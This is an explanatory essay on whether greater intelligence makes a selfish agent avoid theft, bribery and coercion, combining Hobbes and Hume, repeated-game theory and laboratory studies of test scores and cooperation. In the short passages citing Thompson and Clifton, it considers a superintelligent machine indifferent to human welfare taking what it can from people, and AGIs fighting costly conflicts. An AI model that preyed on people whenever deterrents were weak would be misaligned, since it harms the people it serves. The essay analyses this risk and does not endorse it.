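# Whether greater intelligence deters theft, bribery and coercion

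## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

The prudential argument is that an intelligent agent would avoid antisocial behaviour out of self-interest alone. Antisocial behaviour here means gaining at others' expense by theft, bribery, fraud, threats or force. Intelligence means the ability to learn, plan and predict consequences. The argument applies even to an agent that feels no kindness or guilt and cares only about its own wealth, safety or projects. Such an agent would leave other people's property alone because it would expect to end up with less if it stole.

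The idea is old. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the opposing case to a character called the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a bargain once the other side has delivered. The Foole already has what he wanted and would gain nothing by doing his part. Hobbes replied that people who know of the breach will not take such a man into their society, and that he cannot survive outside it. David Hume similarly warned that anyone who breaks a promise risks never being trusted again. Plato had already described a case that is difficult for this argument, in which a shepherd finds a ring of invisibility, kills the king and takes the kingdom.

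Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, treats these as episodes in what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called the "reconciliation project", the attempt to show that acting morally is compatible with prudence. Kavka believed that most philosophers of his time expected it to fail. Vanderschraaf distinguishes two approaches. Plato's Socrates argued that injustice corrupts the soul of whoever commits it, even if nobody finds out. Hobbes and Hume appealed to goods that other people can withhold, such as labour and trade. The prudential argument takes the second approach, so it depends on what happens to wrongdoers.

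A recent version of the claim concerns superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people. Thompson (2025) considers one that wants to acquire things and has no concern for human welfare, and argues that it would stop short of full predation under fairly weak conditions. If people can flee to a rival machine, competition limits what each machine can take. A machine without rivals still has a stake in what people produce, so it behaves like a calculating autocrat. If it has no long-term stake, people can refuse to produce more, which gives it a reason to trade. Human welfare is worse in each successive case, and a machine that stops short of taking everything may still take a great deal.

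### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Antisocial acts provoke retaliation, drive people to spend on security and damage resources that the wrongdoer also uses.
2. These costs fall on the wrongdoer.
3. The costs that fall on the wrongdoer exceed what it gains by the act.
4. An intelligent agent foresees this.
5. The agent acts on what it foresees.

Therefore an intelligent agent avoids antisocial acts.

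Premises 1 to 3 concern the world: how victims respond, who pays, how large the prize is. Premises 4 and 5 concern the agent.

Most of the argument's appeal comes from premise 1, which is easy to believe because a town full of thieves is a poor town. But a burglar whose break-in leads forty households to buy new locks pays for none of the locks. When almost all of the damage falls on other people, premise 2 is close to false, even if the damage is large. Showing that wrongdoing is bad for everyone together therefore doesn't show that it is bad for the person who does it.

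Premise 3 has a different weakness. Suppose that crime leaves the criminal worse off in nine cases out of ten. An agent that can tell the cases apart will commit only the tenth crime, so the foresight assumed in premise 4 works against the conclusion. The argument supports general honesty only if profitable exceptions almost never occur or if even a very clever agent cannot identify them reliably.

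The list also separates facts about the world from facts about the agent too sharply. The detection probability, the chance that a wrong is noticed and traced to the person who did it, depends partly on how well that person planned. Intelligence may therefore help the agent to avoid penalties as well as to foresee them. Vanderschraaf makes a related point about Hobbes's reply to the Foole, which he finds inconclusive because it relies on assumptions about what the members of a society know in common. Those assumptions may or may not hold in actual societies.

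Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses artificial general intelligence (machines of broad, human-like competence) and raises two doubts that bear on the list. The first is that a conflict costly to us may not be costly to the machines, which amounts to denying premise 3. The second, less obvious doubt is that capable agents might still fall into conflicts that are costly by their own standards, meaning that another outcome was available that every party preferred. If so, an agent can foresee a bad outcome and still be unable to avoid it.

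### Intelligence, patience, self-control and goals

People who discuss clever wrongdoers tend to confuse four properties. In studies of people, intelligence is what cognitive tests measure. Patience is how much weight an agent gives to later rewards relative to earlier ones. Self-control is the ability to stick to a decision when tempted. Goals are what the agent wants.

An agent can be intelligent without being patient or caring about others. A bookkeeper may foresee that an embezzlement will be discovered in two years and take the money anyway, because two good years are all the bookkeeper cares about. Another agent may understand exactly how much its victim will suffer and give that suffering no weight. The prudential argument, that stealing is against the thief's own interests, is meant for this second kind of agent. Evidence that intelligent people are kinder than average therefore supports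 the argument less than it seems to. If they refrain from stealing because they dislike hurting people, we learn something about their goals but little about whether stealing would benefit them.

The properties overlap in people, which makes them hard to study separately. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, describe a failure that psychologists call goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but does not apply it. In the experiment they cite, by Duncan and colleagues, people watched pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out the item on the right if it was a letter. An occasional minus sign meant they should switch to the left. People with lower test scores tended to ignore the sign.

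Proto and colleagues similarly expected that when cheating brings a gain now and a loss later, a player might decide to cooperate and then cheat anyway. They also thought that a typical college student could find the cooperative solution to the simple games they used. If so, high scorers could cooperate more often because they carry out their decisions more consistently, even if all the players understand the game equally well. That would support premise 5 for people like those tested and have little effect on the case for premise 4. They measured intelligence separately from conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline, and agreeableness, which includes altruism.

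### The prisoner's dilemma and some terms from economics

The standard model of the conflict between private and common interest is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who holds two robbers in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses and testifies against a silent partner. Each robber does better by confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve more time than if they had kept quiet.

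Proto and colleagues used the payoffs below in their experiments. Cooperating means dealing honestly, and defecting means cheating. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| First player defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for the first player in both cases, and the second player can reason in the same way. If both do, they get 25 each instead of the 48 each they would have got by cooperating. Neither has miscalculated, and both may have foreseen the result, which is how the second of Clifton's doubts can prove justified.

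The sizes of the gaps matter too. A lone defector gains 2 points and the victim loses 36, so their joint total drops from 96 to 62. Against someone who is going to cheat anyway, defecting saves 13 points. With these payoffs, fear of being cheated is a much stronger inducement to defect than greed. In many real thefts, the prize can be many times what honest dealing would have brought, so this game only measures how players respond to a mild temptation.

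Five more terms are needed.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, because a player who switches to cooperating while the other keeps defecting drops from 25 to 12. Mutual cooperation in a single round is not, because a player who switches to defecting rises from 48 to 50. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another outcome, since each gets 25 from mutual defection and 48 from mutual cooperation.

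A *repeated game* is one that the same parties play again and again, so they can reward or punish each other's past conduct. A grocer and a farmer who trade every week are in one, but a tourist buying a watch from a street seller usually is not. Hobbes and Hume both thought the Foole's mistake was to treat a bargain as the only one that would ever matter to him.

The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 48 in the next round counts as 43.2 now, and the same payoff one round later counts as about 38.9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as discounting. So a factor of 0.9 may describe a slightly impatient player in a relationship that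 will certainly continue, or a perfectly patient one who sees a one-in-ten chance that each meeting is the last. The factor therefore depends on an agent's circumstances as well as its patience, and a very patient agent that is about to leave town still has a low one.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on someone other than the one who acts. One example is the money the burglar's neighbours spend on locks. Whenever wrongdoing does its harm through externalities, that supports premise 1 but not premise 2.

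A *public good* benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. In *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*, the economist Garett Jones uses a potluck dinner to illustrate why cooperation is hard. Each guest does best by bringing a bag of chips and eating other people's casseroles, but if all twenty guests do this, there are only chips to eat. In a laboratory version, players put as much money as they like into a pot, the experimenter doubles it, and everyone shares the result equally. With four players, each dollar put in returns 50 cents to the giver and gives 50 cents to each of the other three.

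### One clever agent or a cleverer population

Two writers who have done much to popularise the link between intelligence and cooperation make claims about whole societies as well as individuals.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *A History of Violence*, argues that violence has declined over long stretches of history, partly because of an "escalator of reason". He argues that as literacy and education spread, people think more abstractly, find it harder to put their own interests above other people's, and come to see cycles of violence as futile. He adds that people and societies with more education and higher measured intelligence commit fewer violent crimes and cooperate more in experimental games.

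Only part of this is prudential. Seeing that a feud is futile is a matter of self-interest, but no longer putting one's own interests first is a change of goals, which the prudential argument is not entitled to assume. A record of violent crime is also weak evidence about fraud or bribery, where planning matters more.

Pinker (2011), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, is rather pessimistic that self-interest alone can prevent aggression. He turns the prisoner's dilemma into a "Pacifist's Dilemma" with invented payoffs: 5 to each side for peace, 10 for a victorious aggressor, minus 100 for its victim and minus 50 to each side for war. The two sides together do far better at peace, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Pinker looks for remedies that change these payoffs. If a state takes 15 points from an aggressor, for example, victory yields minus 5, which is worse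 than peace. The penalty restrains the aggressor, who needs only enough intelligence to notice it.

Jones, who has also compared cooperation across experiments with students, holds that people with higher IQ scores tend to be more patient, more willing to make a friendly first move and quicker to understand what game they are playing. There are many exceptions, and Jones accepts that clever people might exploit others when they find a way to. In *Hive Mind*, Jones makes a larger claim about nations. Test scores predict only modest differences in earnings between individuals, yet nations in the bottom tenth for scores are about one-eighth as rich and productive as those in the top tenth. Jones explains this puzzle largely by externalities, meaning that people benefit from their neighbours' skill and cooperativeness without paying for them. Jones also reports that nations with higher scores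 tend to have less corrupt institutions, even after allowing for income and other factors.

The national figures are correlations. Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, the economists whose study Jones builds on, thought simple comparisons between countries appeared to overstate the causal effect of test scores, but Jones suspects they do not.

Even if Jones is right about groups, it does not follow that the same is true of a single agent. A country could become more honest as its citizens became more intelligent, even if its most intelligent citizen had the least reason to be honest. When a whole population becomes more intelligent, potential victims get better at remembering who cheated them, drafting contracts and auditing, so the costs in premises 2 and 3 may rise. (Thieves also improve, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.) When only one agent becomes more intelligent, its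 potential victims are no better at protecting themselves, and the agent may be harder to catch.

Proto and colleagues had their experimental subjects play with people of similar intelligence, so their results describe groups of similar players. Mixed groups can behave differently. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less intelligent. In a second game, where two players must coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome when the difference in payoffs was small, which reduced coordination.

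## When the threat of retaliation makes honesty pay

Hobbes and Hume answered the Foole by pointing to the bargains he would lose later. Repeated game theory makes this answer precise by specifying how high the discount factor must be for those bargains to outweigh the gain from cheating now.

### Permanent retaliation

Game theorists call the harshest response to cheating *grim trigger*. A grim player cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. Suppose a selfish player faces a grim partner, with the payoffs of 50, 48, 25 and 12 given earlier and a discount factor of δ.

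If the player always cooperates, they earn 48 in every round. The total value is 48 + 48δ + 48δ² + … = 48/(1 − δ).

If the player defects now, they earn 50 once. The partner then defects forever, and the player's best reply is to do the same, which earns 25 a round. The total value is 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, so δ must be at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. A player who is sure of facing a grim partner should therefore deal honestly even if each meeting has a 90 percent chance of being the last.

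Permanent retaliation also costs the victim 23 points a round, which weakens the threat. Two intelligent players might see this and agree to make up, and a cheater who expects to be forgiven has little to fear. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that for most of the payoffs they used, including these, cooperation is still possible under most definitions of this problem. The players can choose a punishment that favours the victim, in which only the cheater has to deal honestly for a while, so the victim has no reason to call it off.

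### Doubt about the partner

The figure of 0.08 is for a player who knows the partner is grim. If the partner always defects, an honest first move loses the player 13 points. Grim trigger passes a stricter test, *risk dominance*, if it is still the better choice when the partner is equally likely to be grim or to always defect.

Against a grim partner, playing grim earns 48/(1 − δ) and always defecting earns 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Against a constant defector, playing grim earns 12 + 25δ/(1 − δ) and always defecting earns 25/(1 − δ). Adding up the two results for each strategy and comparing them gives

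δ ≥ (50 + 25 − 48 − 12)/(50 − 12) = 15/38, or about 0.39.

By the same calculation, honesty is the better choice only if a player is confident enough that the partner is grim. At a discount factor of 0.1, cooperation is an equilibrium, but the player would need to be 96 percent sure. At 0.5, 38 percent is enough, and at 0.75 about 16 percent. Doubt can therefore make two players cheat each other even when both would have preferred to be honest. Intelligence may not remove the doubt, given the distrust that Lambrecht and colleagues found among their more intelligent players.

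In the laboratory, experienced players cooperate more when a game passes the stricter test, though many still defect.

### Larger temptations

Both thresholds rise as cheating becomes more attractive. Dal Bó and Fréchette varied the reward for mutual honesty, which gives the first three rows below. In the last two rows, the reward stays at 48 and the prize for cheating rises instead.

| Reward for mutual honesty | Prize for cheating | Threshold if sure of a grim partner | Threshold under even doubt |
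|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 48 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 48 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For a perfectly patient player, the threshold for deterring a theft worth 1,000 points is a relationship that lasts about 42 rounds on average. Doubling the prize roughly doubles the required length. So for any relationship that may end, some prize is large enough to make betrayal worthwhile, and premise 3 of the prudential argument fails for that prize.

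The calculation also holds only if the thief will still need the victim's business. Someone who steals enough to retire loses nothing when the victim refuses to trade again.

### The folk theorem

Many arrangements besides honesty can also be equilibria. The *folk theorem* states that if players are patient enough and can see what everyone does, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each player more, on average, than the minimum the others could force on them. With the payoffs used here, that minimum is 25, because a player who always defects gets at least 25 whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

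Some of the other equilibria are very unfair. Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Ann defects and Bob cooperates. Ann averages 49 points a round and Bob averages 30. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. Bob would then get 25 a round, so if the discount factor is above about 0.65, he does best by letting Ann cheat him every other round. Both of them understand this, and the threat of retaliation keeps the theft going.

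The definition of rationality doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should choose. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". This multiplicity is a serious problem for the prudential argument, because a patient and intelligent agent may have good reason to stay honest in an honest community, but would also have good reason to defect among defectors, or to take Ann's role if someone else would accept Bob's.

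### Axelrod's tournaments

To find out which strategies do well in practice, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers around 1980 to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the first tournament, in which 14 programs and one that chose at random each played every other program, and a copy of itself, for 200 rounds. The simplest program submitted, *tit for tat*, scored the most points in total. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs and a game length that the players did not know, and tit for tat won again.

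Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and it is easy to understand. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in any match. It won by earning decent scores with almost every opponent, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

Tit for tat's victory depended partly on the rules. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with the winner of each group going into a final. Tit for tat won only 11 percent of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30 percent. But the eight programs that were never the first to defect won 99.7 percent between them, so the case for never defecting first held up much better than the case for tit for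 tat itself.

Tit for tat's success also depended on its opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs. The average cooperation rate was high, at 75 percent, because entrants knew tit for tat had won the first tournament and many designed their programs to cooperate with it.

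Knight and colleagues then entered the old programs in a tournament of 272 strategies. Computers had developed most of the top strategies by trial and error, and tit for tat was not among the top sixteen. The leaders cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker opponents. This is a problem for the prudential argument, because the more sophisticated players did well partly by learning which opponents they could cheat.

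### Feuds begun by mistake

Axelrod's programs carried out their moves without error. In real dealings, an honest party can look like a cheat because a payment goes missing or someone misreads a message.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the victim retaliates, while the first player copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another error interrupts them, and each averages 31 points a round instead of 48. Two grim players do worse, because each gets 25 points a round after the first mistake. If each makes a mistake in 1 percent of rounds, the first one comes after about 50 rounds on average.

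One remedy is *generous tit for tat*, which forgives each defection with a fixed probability. With the standard payoffs, even a perfectly patient opponent gains nothing by constant defection unless the strategy forgives more than 92 percent of the time. If the prize for cheating rises from 50 to 80, that limit falls to 42 percent. An opponent who cheats once and then goes back to cooperating is harder to deter. With the larger prize, that opponent gains if the strategy forgives more than 11 percent of the time.

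*Win-stay, lose-shift* cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice and defects after any round in which they differed. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. But against someone who never retaliates, a player following this rule who steals by accident will keep stealing, because they have no reason to stop.

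Cooperation can also collapse when strategies become too forgiving. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members copy successful neighbours and occasionally try something new at random. Cooperative populations tended to grow more lenient until defectors could take over. In populations of 1,000 with frequent experimentation, a mixture of strategies slowed this drift, and cooperation prevailed in every prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation gave the highest payoff. Cooperation often failed in populations of 100. A large society may therefore settle on honesty through imitation, even though reasoning alone would not have singled it out and no lone agent can bring it about by being clever.

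Greater intelligence helps prevent accidental feuds when it lets people tell mistakes from betrayals and explain their own mistakes. It also helps a cheat pass off thefts as mistakes and work out how many the other side will forgive.

### Reputation and strangers

Retaliation by the victim is a weak deterrent when the two parties seldom meet. Suppose a trader serves 100 customers in turn, one a day, and the business has a 1 percent chance of closing each day. The chance that it is still open when a given customer returns is about 37 percent, so the discount factor between their meetings is about 0.37. That is enough to deter cheating if the trader is sure that the customer would retaliate forever, but not if the trader thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of this. With 300 customers, the discount factor falls to about 0.05, and cheating is profitable even if every victim retaliates forever.

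If news of the first fraud reaches all the customers, the trader risks losing the next day's business as well, and the relevant discount factor is 0.99. This is *indirect reciprocity*, in which people treat others according to how they have treated third parties. Hobbes's reply to the Foole relied on a similar mechanism.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that a reputation system needs two rules. An action rule sets how people treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule sets how they update reputations after seeing what someone did. The simplest assessment rule lowers the reputation of anyone who refuses to cooperate. But this includes people who refuse to deal with a known thief, which discourages them from punishing thieves. The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, now called the "leading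 eight", that avoid this by treating a refusal as justified if the other person had a bad reputation.

These rules work well if everyone agrees about who is in good standing, but less well when people judge privately from unreliable information. If one observer thinks a refusal was justified and another thinks it was unprovoked, each then disapproves of people who side with the other. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, populations can split into groups that hardly cooperate with each other, though allowing finer grades of reputation than good and bad can help. When the same pairs meet very often, people may do better to rely on their own experience. The simulations in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) produced more cooperation through direct retaliation than through reputation when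 the discount factor was 0.99.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the prospect of punishment by others. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes an experiment in Kampala in which people divided money with a recipient. They gave more to members of their own ethnic group than to outsiders, but only when the recipient could see who they were. The researchers concluded that people feared sanctions from within their group, since greater affection for its members would have led them to give more whether or not they could be seen.

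Honesty is harder to sustain among complete strangers. In theory, even anonymous people can keep each other honest through contagion. Anyone who has been cheated starts cheating everyone they meet, their victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the person who began it. Wolitzky explains that this threat is fragile if each member of a large population has even a small chance of being someone who always cheats. One more such person makes almost no difference to how the population behaves, so a selfish player might as well always cheat too. In a large enough population, average payoffs then stay close to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the players are. Gossip can solve this problem because each conversation may carry news about many people, whereas recognising people one rarely meets is not enough.

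Online markets do the same with ratings, but traders have found ways around them. A seller with a ruined reputation can return under a new name, so traders may have to treat every newcomer with suspicion until they earn a good reputation. Wolitzky also cites evidence that eBay sellers gave bad ratings to buyers who had complained about them. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings.

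A more intelligent community keeps better records, which protect strangers, but a clever individual is also better able to notice when there are no records. Every deterrent in this group depends partly on how often wrongs go undetected.

### A known last round

Repetition can also fail to keep people honest, even if they know each other well, when they know when their dealings will end. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Neither can retaliate after the tenth, so both defect in that round. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, where honesty would earn no reward in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to all the earlier rounds, so two perfectly rational players defect from the start and get 25 points a round.

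Foresight can undermine cooperation. Proto and colleagues cite a study of the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to keep the larger share of a growing pot or pass it on. People who were better at backward induction played closer to the theoretical prediction, which is to take the money at once. But Proto and colleagues also cite a one-shot trust game in which people with higher test scores handed over more money to a partner who was free to keep it, although theory predicts that they should hand over nothing. Intelligent people do not always carry the reasoning through to its conclusion, or perhaps they doubt that their partners will.

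Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one. They found that the details of the game strongly affect how much people cooperate at first, contrary to a strict reading of backward induction. Players commonly cooperate until shortly before the end, and with practice they gradually begin to defect earlier.

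Theorists have looked for reasons why cooperation might survive when players know which round is the last. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that it can if there is a limit, possibly a very high one, on how complex the players' strategies may be. The intuition is that defecting only in round 1,000 requires a strategy complex enough to count to 1,000. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) supposes instead that each player chooses a single probability of following grim trigger and applies it in every round. A player who wants to cheat in the last round must then become less reliable in all the earlier ones, and if the game is long enough, the player loses more than they gain.

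Both results work by preventing an agent from treating the last round separately, which is the exception a clever cheat would want to make. An agent that can count ahead to that round and make the exception faces the original problem again. More intelligence therefore does harm here, unless the agent can also commit to a rule and convince others that it has done so. Keeping the end date uncertain is often easier.

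### Victims who cannot strike back

All of these calculations assume that the victim can make the thief worse off. Suppose retaliation reduces the thief's income only to P a round, rather than to 25 as grim trigger would. The discount factor must then be at least 2/(50 − P), which is 0.4 if P is 45 and 0.67 if P is 47. Once P reaches 48, the thief loses nothing from retaliation, and honesty doesn't pay in any relationship that might end.

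Small children, people without legal standing, and anyone whose labour or trade the thief can do without may be unable to retaliate. The prospect of meeting such a victim every day for years does not deter even an extremely patient thief, because it only provides more chances to steal.

Greater intelligence in a thief tends to make matters worse, because a thief that can find substitutes for what its victims provide raises P. Greater intelligence in the victims can lower P again if it helps them organise or find an ally. The ally must be strong enough to hurt the thief and have its own reason to do so.

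## Experiments on intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

When the same people keep meeting, a selfish player often does better by dealing honestly. Several research groups have tested whether people with higher test scores are more likely to do so.

In a 2008 study, Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that others had run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Each school's average score on the SAT, a college admission test, stood in for the players' own scores. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their school's average.

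A school's average test score is a crude measure of the players' intelligence, because students who volunteer for experiments may differ from their classmates. Selective universities also differ from others in wealth and in many other ways. Even if intelligence does explain the pattern, we can't tell from school averages whether clever students cooperate more with everyone or only with other clever students.

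Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, analyzed individuals and pairs separately. They had 167 students play ten rounds with a fixed partner and then take a Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns. Mutual cooperation paid each player $1 a round, while a lone defector got $1.50.

The higher a pair's average score, the more often both students cooperated in the same round. In an average pair, both cooperated in 22 percent of rounds. When both students scored one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about five students in six, the figure was about 32 percent. The estimated relationship between a student's own score and how often that student cooperated was also positive, but too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero. High scorers were no more likely to cooperate in the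 first round. When both players cooperated in that round, high scorers were more likely to cooperate again in the second, but this result rests on only 51 players.

Earlier results were mixed. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a study in which twins played 100 rounds against each other. Pairs with higher average intelligence scores cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.31. In another study, with 150 rounds, the correlation was 0.1 and could have been due to chance. Several studies of individuals found no reliable relationship.

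In the ten-round game, the abler pairs cooperated more, even though the students knew which round was the last and, by backward induction, the abler pairs should have been the first to stop cooperating. An experiment by Duffy and Smith suggests that mental capacity can help with both cooperation and betrayal. Some players had to remember a seven-digit number during the game, and others only two digits. Those with the easier task cooperated somewhat more in the early rounds and then switched to defecting faster in the last five, though the evidence for this was limited.

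### Groups sorted by test score

The most informative experiments are those of Proto and colleagues, published in 2019. They recruited 792 people at the University of Warwick, most of whom had never studied game theory. Participants took tests on one day and returned two days later to play the games. Some played only with people who had similar intelligence scores, while others played in mixed groups or groups sorted by personality. The experimenters did not explain the sorting, and only one or two of the roughly 100 people they asked afterwards guessed that it had to do with intelligence.

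In each session, participants played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, usually for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each game. The payoffs were 50, 48, 25 and 12, as in the previous section. Each game had a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted four rounds on average. That is long enough to make honesty worthwhile, even for a player who has considerable doubts about the partner.

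High and low scorers cooperated about equally often in their first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent among the high scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among the low scorers.

High scorers decided faster and so played more games in the session, which might explain part of the difference between the groups. But Proto and colleagues still found a difference after the same number of rounds, when they estimated that 21 percent of the high scorers were defecting constantly, compared with 43 percent of the low scorers. Constant defection was the least profitable strategy in both groups.

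Whether high scorers cooperated depended on the game. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, high and low scorers both cooperated little, apart from one session of high scorers in which cooperation rose. Cooperation was still an equilibrium in these shorter games, but given how the others in their sessions were playing, high scorers earned about the same from constant defection as from a strategy such as tit for tat. Low scorers earned about 8 percent more from constant defection.

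### Mistakes or kindness

Proto and colleagues suspected that low scorers were failing to carry out a plan they understood, as participants had in the goal neglect experiments. They tested this with three more games, each with the same 75 percent chance of another round.

In a *stag hunt*, two players each get 48 if they hunt a stag together. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. In a *battle of the sexes*, if the players settle on an outcome, the one who prefers it gets 48 and the other gets 25. They get nothing if they fail to agree, so the fair solution is to take turns. The last game was a variant of the battle of the sexes with a compromise that pays each player 48.

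| Game | Payoff a round from cooperating | Payoff from departing alone | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | 50 | Large |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 48 | 52 | Large |
| Stag hunt | 48 | 25 | None of note |
| Battle of the sexes | 48 and 25 in turn | 0 | Small, mainly in learning to take turns |

The two groups differed greatly only when a player could gain immediately by breaking the arrangement. In the stag hunt, a player who abandons a successful partnership immediately loses 23 points. Both groups soon learned to hunt the stag and kept doing so. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, high scorers were somewhat quicker to start taking turns, but pairs in both groups rarely deviated once they had started.

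Low scorers in the prisoner's dilemma were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues count this as an error, because none of the strategies they identified made it worthwhile. If the partner is playing tit for tat, a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points now and loses 36 in the next round, if there is one. With a 75 percent chance of another round, the expected net loss is 25 points. Small differences in how often players made this error accumulated, since each unprovoked defection gave the partner a reason to retaliate.

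These players may have defected because they expected their partners to defect next, rather than by mistake. The stag hunt is evidence against this explanation, because a player who fears desertion in that game also has good reason to switch to hares, yet low scorers did not switch more often. It doesn't rule the explanation out, since partners in the stag hunt aren't tempted to cheat and players therefore have less to fear from them.

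People who scored high on intelligence showed little sign of being kinder. High and low scorers gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. High scorers were also at least as likely as low scorers to retaliate when someone defected against them. Agreeableness had a different effect from intelligence. Groups that scored high on agreeableness cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference then mostly disappeared.

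Surprisingly, more conscientious groups cooperated less. Proto and colleagues traced this to caution, one component of conscientiousness. So self-discipline, as measured by a personality questionnaire, apparently does not explain why people with high intelligence scores cooperated.

These results fit premise 5 of the prudential argument, that an intelligent agent acts on what it foresees. *Leadership under the shadow of the future* (Drouvelis and Pearce, 2023) gives some reason to think that intelligence also affects which plan people choose. In its repeated public goods game, a leader contributed first and a follower responded. Participants wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation, so they could not depart from their plan in the middle of a game or learn from earlier games.

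About half chose something like tit for tat, whatever their scores. But each extra point on the 36-point Raven's test lowered the chance that a leader would choose to free-ride by about 1 percent, and higher-scoring followers were less likely to choose a strategy like grim trigger. Drouvelis and Pearce then simulated over 9,000 pairings of these strategies. Pairs with above-average scores contributed and earned more than pairs with below-average scores.

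### Clever players in mixed company

Most of the high scorers' advantage in the 2019 study came from playing with each other. Proto and colleagues estimated that, after equal experience, high scorers earned 39.9 points a round and low scorers 33.6. A player who chose the best available strategy would have earned 42.4 among the high scorers but only 36.8 among the low scorers, less than the typical high scorer earned.

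Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested what happens when people with high and low intelligence test scores play together. They recruited 214 people in Heidelberg, assigned about half of them to sessions by score and put the rest in mixed sessions. Participants didn't know each other's scores. Low scorers did better in mixed sessions and high scorers did worse, with a net gain.

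In the first 20 games, players in the high-scoring sessions earned about 2.5 points more than players in the mixed sessions and cooperated about 10 percent more often, while players in the low-scoring sessions earned about 5.6 points less and cooperated about 22 percent less often. After that, the mixed sessions caught up with the high-scoring ones, but the low-scoring sessions remained behind. The high scorers' losses from mixing were therefore mostly temporary, while the low scorers gained from it throughout the experiment.

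When mixed with lower scorers, high scorers also became harsher and were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected against them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players who make more mistakes push everyone towards stricter strategies. They contrast this result with an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which players became more forgiving when the experimenters introduced errors into their choices. This may be because punishing a partner can't prevent errors that the experimenters introduce.

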